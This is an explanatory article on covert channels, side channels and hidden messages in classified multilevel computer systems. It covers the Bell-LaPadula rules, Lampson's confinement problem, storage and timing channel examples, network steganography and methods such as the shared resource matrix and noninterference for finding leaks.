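# Covert Channels and Side Channels in Classified Computing: How Leaks from Isolated Software Are Graded

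## Classified computers and the problem of confining a program

A covert channel is a path by which a program passes information, against the rules of the computer it runs on, through a feature not designed for communication. For example, a program that cannot write to any file its accomplice may read can still fill a shared disk or overload the processor, and the accomplice can watch for the effect. In a side channel, an attacker works out a secret by timing a computation or recording the radio signals that the hardware gives off, without needing an accomplice inside the machine. Much of the early work on covert channels came out of classified computing in the 1970s, when the US military wanted a single computer to serve people with different security clearances. Engineers found that they could rarely remove every covert channel, so they began to grade the ones that remained. Some grades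 are based on how many bits per second a channel carries, and others on the effort an attack takes or the distance at which somebody can pick up the signal.

### Levels, labels and access rules

US national security information is classified, in rising order, as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the "Orange Book", adds Unclassified as an unofficial label for the rest. A document may also carry one or more compartments, which restrict it to people working on a particular subject. Classification and compartments together make up a security level. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Secret with compartments A and B therefore dominates Secret with A alone. Neither Top Secret with A nor Secret with B dominates the other,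 so a clearance for one gives no right to see the other.

Early computers had little of this problem. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, recalls machines in physically protected rooms, where only authorised staff could touch them and users handed in their jobs on punched cards or tape. Some sites bought separate computers just for highly classified work, according to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine at once, made the problem much harder. Ideally, a person with a Secret clearance could work while a colleague handled Top Secret data on the same machine, and both could use the same programs. A system that holds data of several levels and serves users who lack clearance for some of it is called a multilevel system. An early attempt was the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system, which, according to Weissman's *Security Controls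 in the ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, gave every user, terminal, job and file a security profile that matched the military's classifications, compartments and need-to-know.

Ordinary file permissions do not suffice for this. They are discretionary: a user who has access to a file can pass that access on, and so can a program running on the user's behalf. Under mandatory access control the system itself compares the label on the data with the clearance of the user, and ordinary users cannot waive the result. The best-known mandatory rules grew out of work that Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, first reported from the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US Air Force. Bell (2005), in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, dates his burst of modelling to the years from 1972 to 1975. The model divides a computer into subjects (processes acting for users)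 and objects (files, devices and the like), and it has two central rules:

- No reading up, or the simple security condition: a subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's.
- No writing down, or the \*-property ("star property"): a subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's.

The first rule carries over from paper documents. The second exists to restrain programs more than people. It looks odd because it also stops an officer who is working at Top Secret from writing an Unclassified memo. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics time-sharing system, pointed out in a 1990 conference poster, hosted on the site Multicians, that a spy can always memorise a secret and type it into an unclassified file later. The rule guards against software that leaks secrets while a loyal officer is using it.

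Such software is a Trojan horse, a program that does its stated job while secretly serving someone else. Designers of multilevel systems assume that any application may be one. Loepere (1984) explains in *Covert Channel Analysis*, a technical bulletin for the Multics project, that even on secure systems, people with comparatively low clearances probably write most of the programs. When a user with a high clearance runs a Trojan horse, it can secretly read every classified file that user may read. Limiting the author to installing the program at a low level doesn't help much. Proctor and Neumann (1992) note in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that a program from a low level can usually run at any higher one, because otherwise legitimate software would be inconvenient to install.

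The designer therefore concentrates trust in the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. The TCB usually includes key parts of the operating system. The Department of Defense took its design goals for the TCB from a 1972 Air Force study by James P. Anderson's company, which required the mechanism that checks each access to resist tampering, run at every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. If the mechanism meets these goals, the system can tolerate hostile software everywhere else. Bell and LaPadula proved that if the system starts in a secure state and every operation preserves security, no sequence of operations leads to an insecure state.

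### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, reached the same difficulty from the commercial side. A customer runs a program, which Lampson calls the service, that belongs to someone else. Suppose the system already stops the service from accessing any data except what the customer gives it. The service can still compute the wrong answer, which the customer at least has as evidence, or pass the customer's input to the service's owner, generally without any sign that it has done so. Confinement means running the service so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Lampson wanted this to hold for any program, even though a confined program might well stop working.

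In his first and most obvious examples, a service that keeps memory between calls can collect data and hand it over when its owner next calls. It can also write to a permanent file in the owner's directory or send a message to a process the owner controls. It can create a temporary file and grant the owner access, and if the owner checks often enough, he can read the file before the service finishes and the file disappears. Banning temporary files would unreasonably restrict what a service can compute.

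The bill is harder to secure because the service's owner has to receive a copy, and the service can encode information in the items or the amount. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would be much harder. If the owner pays for the computer time, the service can also leak information through the amount of time it uses. Having the customer pay instead prevents this second leak.

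Then comes a leak in which the service writes nothing at all. Many systems have an interlock that stops one program from opening a file for writing while another has it open for reading. Whether a file is open is then a one-bit variable. The service sets it to 1 by opening the file and to 0 by closing it, and the owner's program reads it by trying to open the file and seeing whether the attempt fails. With three files, one for data and two as clocks, the programs can send a stream of bits:

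1. The sender sets the data file to the bit it wants to send, then sets its own clock to 1.
2. The receiver sees the sender's clock at 1, reads the bit, and sets its own clock to 1.
3. The sender sees this and sets its clock back to 0.
4. The receiver does the same, and the sender starts on the next bit.

All the service needs is permission to read some files that its owner can write.

The last example uses no files. A service can vary how much it computes relative to its input and output, or how often it makes the system fetch pages of memory from disk (its paging rate). This speeds up or slows down other programs on the machine, and the owner's program can measure the change. The channel is noisy, but codes from information theory can carry a message over it reliably as long as the effect is not zero, though perhaps at a very low rate.

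About 1976, Bob Mullen demonstrated a working covert channel to Van Vleck, a colleague at Honeywell who had told him a few days earlier that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter. Mullen used two processes on a large Multics installation at MIT, under average load. When someone typed text into the first process, the second typed it out a few seconds later, with an occasional X where it had lost its place. The sender read or did not read certain pages of a public library file, and the receiver timed its own reads of those pages to find out which were already in memory. Neither man computed the rate, but Van Vleck estimated that it was about teletype speed. Mullen's demonstration is a better guide than Van Vleck's earlier view to what an attacker could do in those years, because it ran on a working system alongside other people's jobs.

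Lampson sorted his examples into three categories. Storage channels use something that the supervisor (the core of the operating system) maintains and that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. All of his examples involving files are storage channels, including the one that uses the interlock. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are paths not intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the system. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the term "covert" has since widened to cover both storage and timing channels, and that people now treat legitimate channels as a form of information hiding.

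Once a program has no memory between calls, one more rule is enough to stop it from leaking. Lampson named this rule total isolation: a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He also called it "quite impractical". A call here is any transfer of control that the program causes, including every request to the supervisor, even a harmless-looking one to open a file. Some calls happen without an explicit request, because the supervisor takes control whenever a page is missing from memory or a time slice runs out, so a program that obeyed the rule could hardly share a computer with anyone.

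Proctor and Neumann examine the use of a separate computer for each classification level, with no wires between them, which is the closest an organisation can get in practice to total isolation. Such a system has no covert channels. However, people who need low-level data in a high-level document have to retype it or carry it across on storage media, and the machines cannot coordinate anything automatically. The procedures for working around these limits can become so complex that accidental leaks are frequent and malicious ones are easy to arrange.

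Lampson therefore relaxed the rule. Under transitivity, a confined program may call any program that is trusted or is itself confined. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if the supervisor blocks every channel. This is the weakest part of the argument, as Lampson more or less admitted. He doubted that every channel could be rigorously identified in even a moderately complex system, and he asked the reader to accept his examples as a sufficient list for a plausibility argument.

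For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into them. A bill can work this way if it is handled like a purchase order, where the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount, and the vendor can refuse the job. For covert channels, the supervisor must also enforce the caller's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk references, so that an observer sees the same activity whatever the data. Lampson expected this enforcement to take substantial resources. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, he offered the less demanding alternative of limiting the rate at which covert channels can carry information, known as their capacity. Somebody then has to decide how much leakage to accept, and the Department of Defense later published figures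 for this.

### Where access rules fall short

The Bell-LaPadula rules at first seem to solve at least the storage half of the problem. Lipner argued for this in *Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), where he proposed proving that an operating system prevents a "borrowed program" from writing information into storage in violation of a formal policy. He thought either the \*-property or the "high water mark" rule from ADEPT-50 would do. The high water mark rule gives each new object the classification of the most highly classified object its creator has read.

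Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, found a flaw in the second. If other programs can detect that an object exists, whatever its label, a program can send a 10-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 objects for a less classified job to count. The \*-property appeared to forbid creating objects detectably, so Saltzer trusted it and suggested renaming it the "confinement property". The Orange Book's glossary lists that name.

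The \*-property also failed to stop some leaks. Millen describes a meeting at MITRE with the team building an experimental security kernel, a small TCB for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model. At the meeting, Lee Schiller, the kernel's designer, explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing to an impressionable youngster".

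Information can leak this way even when the proof contains no mistake. In Loepere's version, two processes share a disk. The high process takes the last free record to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. The low process then asks for a record and learns the bit from whether it gets one. Both processes have obeyed the access rules, since the high process has written only at its own level and the low process has read no high file. The bit passed through the supervisor's count of free space, which had no label because nobody had thought of it as an object that one process writes and another reads.

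Labelling everything, including the kernel's internal variables, and applying the access rules again works badly, as Millen (1978) explains in *Causal System Security*. Treating processes as subjects and files as objects was acceptable for ordinary programs but too coarse for system software. Suppose a routine copies one unclassified variable to another and then one secret variable to another. It violates the access rules because it reads a secret and writes to an unclassified variable, even though it never copies the secret there. The \*-property usually rejects safe code in this way when applied to a kernel's variables, but it misses the disk quota channel when applied only to files. Millen proposed testing directly whether someone who observes low-level outputs, and controls some of the inputs, can deduce anything about a high-level input.

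The \*-property stops a Trojan horse from leaking data by copying it into a file, but not from leaking it through a covert channel. The Department of Defense therefore claimed too much when it wrote in 1985 that the property had been shown to be "sufficient to prevent the compromise of information by Trojan Horse attacks". The same document required developers to look for covert channels in the higher classes of system, which would have been pointless if the \*-property stopped every such attack.

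Lipner was pessimistic about closing leaks that depend on time. He thought that system designers could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing the covert channel seemed to him to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, *Confinement*, 2009). Van Vleck's poster illustrates the loss of efficiency. To hide the effects of paging, the system would have to do extra bookkeeping and read pages it did not need. To hide the demand for processor time, it would have to reserve time slots for the higher levels and leave the processor idle whenever they had nothing to run, although avoiding such waste is most of the reason for sharing a computer.

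Van Vleck preferred to block the Trojan horse and leave the channel open. Under his scheme, a user could not run a program at Secret until someone had examined and certified it for that level. He expected the examination to be easier than the work engineers already did on kernels. Proctor and Neumann were unconvinced by the general approach. Trained people would have to check every program and every later change, and the machine could have no compiler or command interpreter, since either would let a user create unreviewed code. They doubted that any such multilevel installation existed, and guessed that if one did, it ran a single modest application on a bare processor.

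## What counts as a covert channel, a side channel and a hidden message

Van Vleck's plan to keep Trojan horses out of a system wouldn't stop the leaks that can happen without one. Whether a defence works depends largely on who cooperates in the leak and whether the rules allow them to communicate.

### Who cooperates

In a covert channel, the sender and receiver agree on a code in advance, although the rules forbid them to communicate. Proctor and Neumann describe two Trojan horses working together. One at a high security level feeds secrets into the channel, and one at a lower level reconstructs them for the malicious user. The user does not need the low-level program if the signal is simple enough to interpret directly.

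A side channel leaks a secret through the normal operation of a program that was not designed to leak it. In 1998, for example, Trostle analysed how to learn something about a password from the time a computer spends handling each keystroke. The same effect can serve as a covert channel if one process deliberately interrupts the processor and another times the interruptions. The hardware alone therefore doesn't determine the type of leak.

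The terms are not always kept separate. Proctor and Neumann describe some "special covert channels" that malicious users can exploit without a Trojan horse. These typically reveal how busy the system is at each security level. If the amount of Top Secret activity is itself classified, anyone who can observe the load learns classified information. These are side channels because nobody is sending anything, and checking every program for Trojan horses would not close them. Spectre, an attack on modern processors, falls between the two categories because the attacker makes a non-malicious program act as the sender.

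The parties to a hidden message, by contrast, are allowed to communicate, but only about certain things. The standard example is cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's prisoners' problem. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. Wendy, the warden, reads everything they write and will put both in solitary confinement if she finds anything suspicious. Encryption would not help, because an unreadable letter is itself suspicious. They have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent, which is called steganography. A passive warden can only read the letters, while an active warden can also change them slightly, without altering their meaning, to try to destroy any hidden content.

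The usual example, according to Millen, is a picture in which the sender replaces the two lowest-order bits of each pixel. Nobody would see the difference, and a picture of a million pixels has room for two million hidden bits. A subliminal channel similarly uses cryptography to hide bits. A sender who has two signing keys can sign a permitted message with one key to send a 0 and with the other to send a 1. This is much slower than using a picture, and the censors can still cut the parties off if they find out.

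Lampson's doctored bill is a hidden message by the test of cooperation, because the service is supposed to send a bill. The Department of Defense moved away from Lampson's categories when it applied "covert channel" to any communication channel through which a process can transfer information in violation of the security policy, whatever the designers intended. People who smuggled data in network headers also spoke of covert channels. According to Millen, they did so mostly because nobody had yet coined the term "information hiding". The looser usage survives in teaching. Sekar's lecture slides, *Covert Channels and Side-Channel Attacks*, list steganographic techniques among the covert channels.

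### The policy a channel violates

The most careful definition appears in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written mainly by Virgil Gligor for the National Computer Security Center, which evaluated commercial systems against the Orange Book. Gligor and his colleagues quote four earlier definitions. Lampson's defines a covert channel by whether it was intended to transfer information. The other three define it by the means of transfer: variables that describe the state of a resource, policies for allocating resources, and entities not normally regarded as data objects. None of the four makes clear that whether a channel is covert depends on the security policy.

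Under the fifth definition, which the Center took from work published in 1990, whether a channel is covert depends on the security policy. Let M be a model of a mandatory policy and I(M) its implementation in an operating system. A potential communication between two subjects in I(M) is covert if and only if M forbids any communication between the corresponding subjects. Suppose one policy forbids all communication between a low-level process and a high-level one, while another lets information flow from low to high. A path from low to high is a covert channel under the first policy but permitted under the second, even if the code is identical.

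A system with only discretionary permissions has no covert channels worth looking for, because a Trojan horse there can pass on the user's data openly.

The definition covers policies that protect data from tampering as well as those that protect secrets. The National Computer Security Center gives the example of an accounts-payable program that prints cheques and runs at a high integrity level, meaning that only trusted users should influence it. If a Trojan horse in the program acts as the receiver of a covert channel, an untrusted user can send it instructions and so decide who gets paid.

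### Storage and timing

The Orange Book divides covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, one process writes a storage location and another reads it, whether directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, a process "signals information to another by modulating its own use of system resources", such as processor time, in a way that affects the response time the other process observes.

The National Computer Security Center's main example of a storage channel involves an upgraded directory, which is one classified higher than the directory that contains it. Suppose a Top Secret directory sits inside a Secret one. A Top Secret process can create and delete files in the Top Secret directory, but it cannot remove that directory, because doing so would change the Secret directory above and so count as writing down. A Secret process can remove it, but Unix allows this only if the directory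 is empty.

Unix refuses to remove a directory that isn't empty, and a Top Secret process can use that refusal to send a message to a Secret process. To send a 1, the Top Secret process puts a file in the directory, and to send a 0 it leaves the directory empty. The Secret process then tries to remove the directory, and reads an error as a 1 and a success as a 0. After a success, it has to create a new directory for the next bit. It never sees the file or its name. Multics didn't have this channel because it let users remove a directory together with everything below it. Changing Unix to do the same would break programs that rely on the refusal.

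The quantum-time channel, which Huskamp described in 1978, is an example of a timing channel that uses the processor. A time-sharing system gives each process the processor for a short period called a quantum, typically between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds. The sender uses a small part of its quantum to send a 0 and a larger part to send a 1. It can stop early by setting an alarm and going to sleep, or by requesting a page of memory that the system has to fetch. The receiver measures how long it waits for its own turn. If no other processes are running and the sender runs for 20 milliseconds to send a 0 and 80 to send a 1, the receiver can easily tell them apart.

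In Huskamp's other version, the interquantum-time channel, the sender and receiver agree on a series of moments. At each one, the sender runs if the next bit is a 1 and blocks itself if it is a 0. The receiver can tell which the sender did because two processes cannot use a single processor at once.

Some channels through shared hardware do not depend on time. For example, some modern processors contain a random number generator, and a Trojan horse can send a bit by exhausting it or leaving it alone. Another program then requests a random number and reads the bit from whether the request fails, which makes this a storage channel.

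The two definitions work well enough until they are applied to Schaefer's disk-arm channel. UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) describes a version in which two virtual machines, one high and one low, share cylinders 100 to 200 of a disk. A cylinder is a set of tracks that the disk arm can reach without moving. The disk serves requests by the SCAN method, in which the arm keeps moving in one direction until there is nothing left to read that way, then turns back.

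1. The low machine reads from cylinder 150, which leaves the arm there.
2. The high machine reads from cylinder 140 to send a 1, or from cylinder 162 to send a 0.
3. The low machine asks for data on cylinders 139 and 161. An arm that has just moved down to 140 reaches 139 first. An arm that has moved up to 162 has nothing further to read in that direction, so it turns back and reaches 161 first.
4. The low machine gets the bit from the order in which the data arrives.

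By the usual definition this is a storage channel, because nobody has used a clock and the position of the arm is the stored value. The low machine could instead time its two requests and read a 1 if the data on cylinder 139 takes less time to arrive than the data on 161. The channel would work as before, but it would now be a timing channel. UC Davis therefore teaches a broader definition, in which a timing channel uses either the timing or the order of accesses to a shared resource.

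Wray (1992), first presented at a conference in 1991, used such cases to question the division between storage and timing channels, arguing that some channels have aspects of both. He proposed a model of timing channels that allows them to have storage characteristics too, and a method for constructing all of a system's channels that have timing characteristics. An existing method could detect every channel with storage characteristics, so the two methods together should find every channel. An analyst then needn't decide which kind a channel is, as long as somebody has searched for both characteristics. Millen recalls that Wray called the disk arm a timing channel with a storage exploitation, but adds that it may have been the other way round.

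The National Computer Security Center wrote that "theoretically no fundamental distinction exists" between storage channels and timing channels, and that it kept the terms only for consistency with the Orange Book. Every timing channel uses at least one stored value, even if that value disappears once the receiver has sensed it. An attacker can also turn a storage channel into a timing channel, by replacing the signals that coordinate the sending and receiving processes with clock readings, or do the reverse.

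Proctor and Neumann explain that the Orange Book requires an analysis of storage channels from class B2 upwards, but of timing channels only from the next class, B3. The developer of a B2 system therefore had less work if a doubtful case like the disk arm counted as a timing channel.

### Synchronisation, noise and combined channels

A sender and receiver that run independently must synchronize, or the receiver will miss some bits and read others twice. Synchronizing generally requires a signal from the sender that a bit is ready and a signal from the receiver that it has read the bit. Lampson's scheme used two of its three files only for these signals.

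In a multilevel system, only the sender's signal has to be covert. The receiver is at the lower level, and the rules let it write to a higher one, so it can acknowledge each bit openly. In an example from UC Davis, the low process starts by creating a file called "ready" at the high level. The high process sees this file, creates another called "1bit" if it wants to send a 1, deletes "ready" and creates "done". The low process cannot read any of these files, but it can try to create a file with the same name and see whether that fails. A failure on "done" means a bit is waiting, and a failure on "1bit" means the bit is a 1. The sender uses the same method for both the timing signal and the data, and the National Computer Security Center warns that an observer may be unable to tell the two apart.

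The sender can also include the timing information in the data instead of using a separate signal, much as network packets carry extra bits to mark where they begin, but this lowers the data rate. In the interquantum-time channel, the sender and receiver use the agreed timetable for timing.

A channel is noiseless if the receiver decodes every bit correctly with probability 1, whatever other processes are doing. The upgraded directory channel is noiseless because the sender and receiver can use a directory that no other process can access. The processor channels are noisy on any machine with other users, since the receiver cannot tell whether it is waiting for the sender or for another process. Error-correcting codes make up for the noise by adding redundant bits, which slows the channel.

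Proctor and Neumann illustrate the delay with a channel that delivers one bit about every 17 minutes, with a 25 percent chance that the bit is wrong. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question can have the sender repeat the answer and believe whichever one comes up more often. After about 18 repetitions, which take about five hours, the spy can be 99 percent confident.

Attackers can also combine channels so that they share the overhead of synchronisation. The National Computer Security Center calls the combination an aggregated channel. In serial aggregation, the high process might set up several upgraded directories, some empty and some not, before the low process tests them in turn. In parallel aggregation, several pairs of senders and receivers work at the same time on different processors. The operating system must be able to schedule the whole group together, or the rate falls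 to that of serial aggregation. On systems that can do this, an analyst who measures each channel separately will underestimate the total leak.

A transient channel passes a fixed amount of data and then stops working. One example is a table whose entries programs can use up but cannot free until the machine restarts. A rate in bits per second describes such a channel poorly, because the damage depends on the total amount of data it can pass. A channel that passes only 128 bits could leak very little of a large archive, but it could leak an entire encryption key.

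### Telling a channel from a bug

If a covert channel is any communication that the policy forbids, then every covert channel is a flaw in the way the system implements the policy. This is awkward for the developers of a class B1 system, who have no duty to analyse covert channels but do have to fix ordinary security bugs. They need some way to tell which of the two they have found. The National Computer Security Center called the question unresolved and offered a test based on how far a leak depends on the particular design:

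- A fundamental channel appears in any operating system, however its designers interpret the security model. The processor channels are fundamental. So are channels through a shared memory bus, which one processor can keep busy to slow down a program on another. Giving each processor its own cache does not help, because the two programs can fill their caches and go on competing for the bus.
- A channel specific to the TCB appears only under one interpretation of the model in a given system. The upgraded directory is one example. Another arises when processes at different levels allocate memory segments from a common pool, which designers can avoid by giving each level its own area, usually with some loss of performance.
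- An unjustifiable channel also depends on one interpretation, but no evidence exists to justify it.

For B1 systems, the Center suggested that developers could leave fundamental channels alone, should handle TCB-specific channels as in the higher classes, and should remove unjustifiable channels.

The word "fundamental" is too strong, since these channels exist only as long as programs at different levels share hardware. Proctor and Neumann wanted to end that sharing by using only single-level processors, connected through specially designed multilevel disk drives and network interfaces. The line between specific and unjustifiable channels is also flawed, because it depends on how good a reason the developer has for keeping the channel. The channel created by the Unix rule about non-empty directories counts as specific because so many programs rely on the rule, but this does not reduce what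 an attacker can send. Proctor and Neumann suspected that developers who tolerate such channels make the "clearly fallacious" assumption that a channel too hard to remove must also be too hard to exploit.

### Hiding data in network traffic

Every network packet begins with a header of control information that ordinary users never see, and much of the header can carry hidden data. Some header bits have no current use, and many receivers don't check them. Ethernet frames must be at least 60 bytes long, so the sending computer pads short ones. If the network standard doesn't prescribe the padding's content, the computer can use stolen data as padding.

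Other fields have a purpose but leave the sender some choice. The identification field of an internet packet helps the receiver reassemble the packet if the network has split it up, and it can hold any number that is unique for a certain time. Rowland proposed multiplying each byte of a secret by 256 and using the result as the identification number, which sends eight bits per packet. But the need to avoid detection can limit this choice. Murdoch and colleagues pointed out that earlier schemes for hiding data in another field, the initial sequence number of a TCP connection, produced numbers with a different distribution from those of real operating systems. A warden who knew the normal distribution could spot them. Murdoch and colleagues then designed versions for Linux and OpenBSD whose numbers looked normal.

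The sender can also vary the intervals between packets without changing the packets themselves, for instance by using a short gap for a 0 and a long one for a 1. Inspecting the packets' contents will not reveal the message. The Information Hiding Patterns Project, which catalogues such techniques, lists this one as "inter-packet times".

Most of these are hidden messages by the test of cooperation, because the computers involved are allowed to exchange packets. Someone can also hide data in packets that other people send. A compromised router can alter the traffic as it passes, and another router further along can read the hidden data and restore the original packets.

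Danezis described a scheme that comes closer to a true covert channel, because the sender and receiver exchange no packets. They use a third computer that numbers its outgoing packets from a single counter. To send the number *n*, the sender gets this computer to send *n* replies. The receiver gets one reply from it before and one after, and works out *n* from the difference between the two packet numbers. The counter works much like the disk quota in Millen's story.

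Even a little hidden data per packet adds up on a busy network. Fisk and colleagues estimated that a large internet site could lose 26 GB a year through a channel that carries one bit per packet, which corresponds to an average of roughly 6,600 packets a second. The estimate assumes that every packet carries a stolen bit and that the receiver sees every packet, so an attacker who had to stay inconspicuous would get less.

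Researchers now tend to classify techniques by what the sender changes. A first taxonomy of this kind appeared in 2015, and *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods* (Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues, 2025) is the current version. It is meant to give several fields that developed separately a common vocabulary, and it uses the term "modifiable object" for the general type of thing that contains or represents the secret. In one of its general patterns, "state/value modulation", the sender changes a state or value. This pattern has variants for networks, text, digital media, file systems and cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment). A narrower pattern covers reserved or unused values, such as the spare bits in a packet header. The older catalogue for networks remains compatible with the new taxonomy. Later in 2025, the Information Hiding Patterns Project added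 further optional attributes for describing a technique and an interactive tool to help researchers and students fill them in.

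## Finding the channels in a design

To find a covert channel in a multilevel system, an analyst looks for a variable inside the TCB that a high process can change through one operation and a low process can observe through another. An operation is a request that any program can make to the TCB, such as creating a file. The National Computer Security Center also counts processor instructions and registers that programs can use directly, so a complete search has to include the hardware.

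The analyst can work from reference manuals, a specification or the source code. Manuals are easy to get, but they describe the system only from the outside and appear too late to change the design. A specification reveals design flaws early, but it can leave things out. When engineers compared the specification of Honeywell's SCOMP system with its code, they found a significant amount of code with no counterpart in the specification, including code for auditing, debugging and performance monitoring. They considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, although its variables could provide a storage channel. Source code may reveal every storage channel except those in hardware, but analysing it takes a lot of skilled labour.

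### Tracing flows through the code

The oldest methods date from the mid-1970s and trace information from one variable to another. The statement "a := b" moves information from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also moves information from v to w, because someone who sees w may be able to tell whether v equals k. The analyst gives each variable a security level, and a tool turns each statement into a formula. For "a := b", the formula requires the level of a to dominate the level of b. A theorem prover then tries to prove the formulas, and each one it fails to prove is a suspected leak. Engineers built such tools for several specification languages, including SPECIAL, Ina Jo and Gypsy.

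This method catches every flow that could create a covert channel in the text it analyses, but it raises many false alarms. In the SCOMP analysis, only 14 of the 68 formulas that could not be proved corresponded to covert channels. In a program of about twenty lines written in Ina Jo, a tool reported 117 illegal flows, 116 of them false.

Most of the trouble comes from assigning security levels to the kernel's internal variables, because a variable's level depends on who is using it at the time. For example, Secure Xenix, a multilevel version of Unix, has an operation that finds or creates a message queue. One caller can change a variable that describes the queue, and another caller's result depends on that variable, so a tool reports a leak between them. But the operation first checks each caller's access rights, and these checks block every illegal case.

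Analysts can avoid such false alarms by working out which levels the variables can have before applying the security rules. Doing this by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. A tool that He and Gligor described in 1990 automated much of the work.

### The shared resource matrix

In 1983, Richard Kemmerer published a method in which the analyst draws up a table called a shared resource matrix and assigns no levels to internal variables. The method works on an English description as well as on a formal specification or code. The Secure Xenix file table can serve as an example. It holds an entry for each file that a program opens, and both "create" and "open" need a free entry. To show every step, suppose that the system also has a "status" operation, which reports a flag that "create" and "open" set when the table is full.

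1. List the operations that programs can call and the attributes of resources that they share. Here the attributes are the number of free entries and the flag.
2. Mark each operation R under every attribute it reads and M under every attribute it modifies. "Create" and "open" read the number of free entries to see whether they can proceed, and modify it when they take one.
3. Add the indirect reads, a step called taking the transitive closure. "Status" reads only the flag, but the flag depends on the number of free entries. "Status" therefore gets an R under that attribute too.
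4. Look for attributes with both an R and an M. Such an attribute may be a channel if one process can modify it and another can read it, and the reader's level does not dominate the writer's. The analyst can dismiss the case if the two processes may communicate anyway, if the reader learns nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver are the same process. Whatever remains is a potential channel.
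5. Work out how two programs would use each potential channel.

| Operation | Free entries in the file table | "Table full" flag |
|---|---|---|
| create | R, M | M |
| open | R, M | M |
| status | R (added in step 3) | R |

The fifth step is easy in this example. When one entry is left, the high process opens a file to send a 1, or leaves the entry free to send a 0. The low process then calls "create" and reads a failure as a 1 and a success as a 0. It doesn't need "status", so removing that operation would leave the channel open.

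The accuracy of the matrix depends on the description the analyst starts from. The National Computer Security Center compared a matrix for three Xenix variables, drawn up from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. The matrix drawn from the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. For the operations that the manuals did connect with these variables, more than half of the marks came only from the code. An engineer relying on the manuals could therefore close one way of using a channel and leave others open. Kemmerer claimed that the method increases assurance that analysts have found all the channels but "does not guarantee it".

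### Potential channels and real ones

A mark in the matrix does not prove that anyone can send a message. In Secure Xenix, the "fork" operation, which starts a new process as a copy of an existing one, also modifies the file table by increasing the count of processes using each open file. But it does not take a free entry, so it cannot cause the failure that the low process is waiting for. The analyst can note this or give the count its own column and move the M for "fork" there.

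Sometimes the code rules out a channel. The Unix operations "read" and "write" call the same internal function with different settings. An analysis of that function alone finds every flow possible under either setting, but a program that can call only "read" can never trigger the flows that require the "write" setting.

Other channels exist only when the system is in the right state. If "create" names a new file, it reduces the number of free inodes, the records that describe files on the disk. If the file already exists, "create" empties it instead, which increases the number of free disk blocks and leaves the number of free inodes unchanged. The sender can therefore use the same call to signal through either of two channels, depending on what it has done beforehand.

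The analyst has to do this last sorting by hand, but it takes comparatively little work because there are usually several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows. The larger risk is dismissing a channel too easily. The separate settings for "read" and "write" show that one use is impossible, but when an analyst merely can't think of a use, a more inventive attacker might still find one.

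### Noninterference

In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer defined what it would mean for no message to get through, rather than listing variables and asking which could carry one. By their definition, one process does not interfere with another when the second would receive exactly the same outputs if the first had done nothing.

To state this formally, treat the TCB as a machine that receives a sequence of inputs from processes and returns an output for each one. Let *w* be any sequence that ends with an input from process *Y*, and let *Y*(*w*) be the output that *Y* gets for that last input. Let *w*/*X* be the same sequence with every input from process *X* deleted. Then *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if, for every such sequence,

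*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*).

The file table fails this test. Suppose it has one free entry. If *X* opens a file and *Y* then tries to create one, *Y* gets an error, but *Y* would have succeeded without *X*'s input. A multilevel system should allow *X* to interfere with *Y* only if *Y*'s level is equal to or higher than *X*'s.

The definition covers whole histories because a leak can be delayed. A system might store *X*'s input and reveal it to *Y* several requests later, so checking only *Y*'s next output is not enough. Nobody can check every possible history one by one, but in 1984 Goguen and Meseguer proved an "unwinding theorem" that reduces the task to checking single steps. Two states of the machine are *Y*-equivalent if *Y* gets the same output from both for any input it makes, and if applying the same input to both, from any process, leads to states that are again *Y*-equivalent. *X*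 is noninterfering with *Y* if and only if every input from *X* takes every state to one that is *Y*-equivalent to it.

In practice, the analyst labels the variables in the machine's state with security levels. Variables at or below *Y*'s level are visible to *Y*, and the rest should be invisible. The analyst then has to prove three conditions:

- What the system returns to *Y* depends only on visible variables.
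- An input from a higher-level process does not change any visible variable.
- No input lets the invisible variables affect the visible ones.

For the file table, the proof fails whether the analyst labels the number of free entries visible or invisible to *Y*. If the number is visible, a high process changes a visible variable by opening a file, which breaks the second condition. If it is invisible, *Y*'s success or failure depends on an invisible variable, which breaks the first. The analyst finds the channel through the failed proof, even if nobody suspected the file table.

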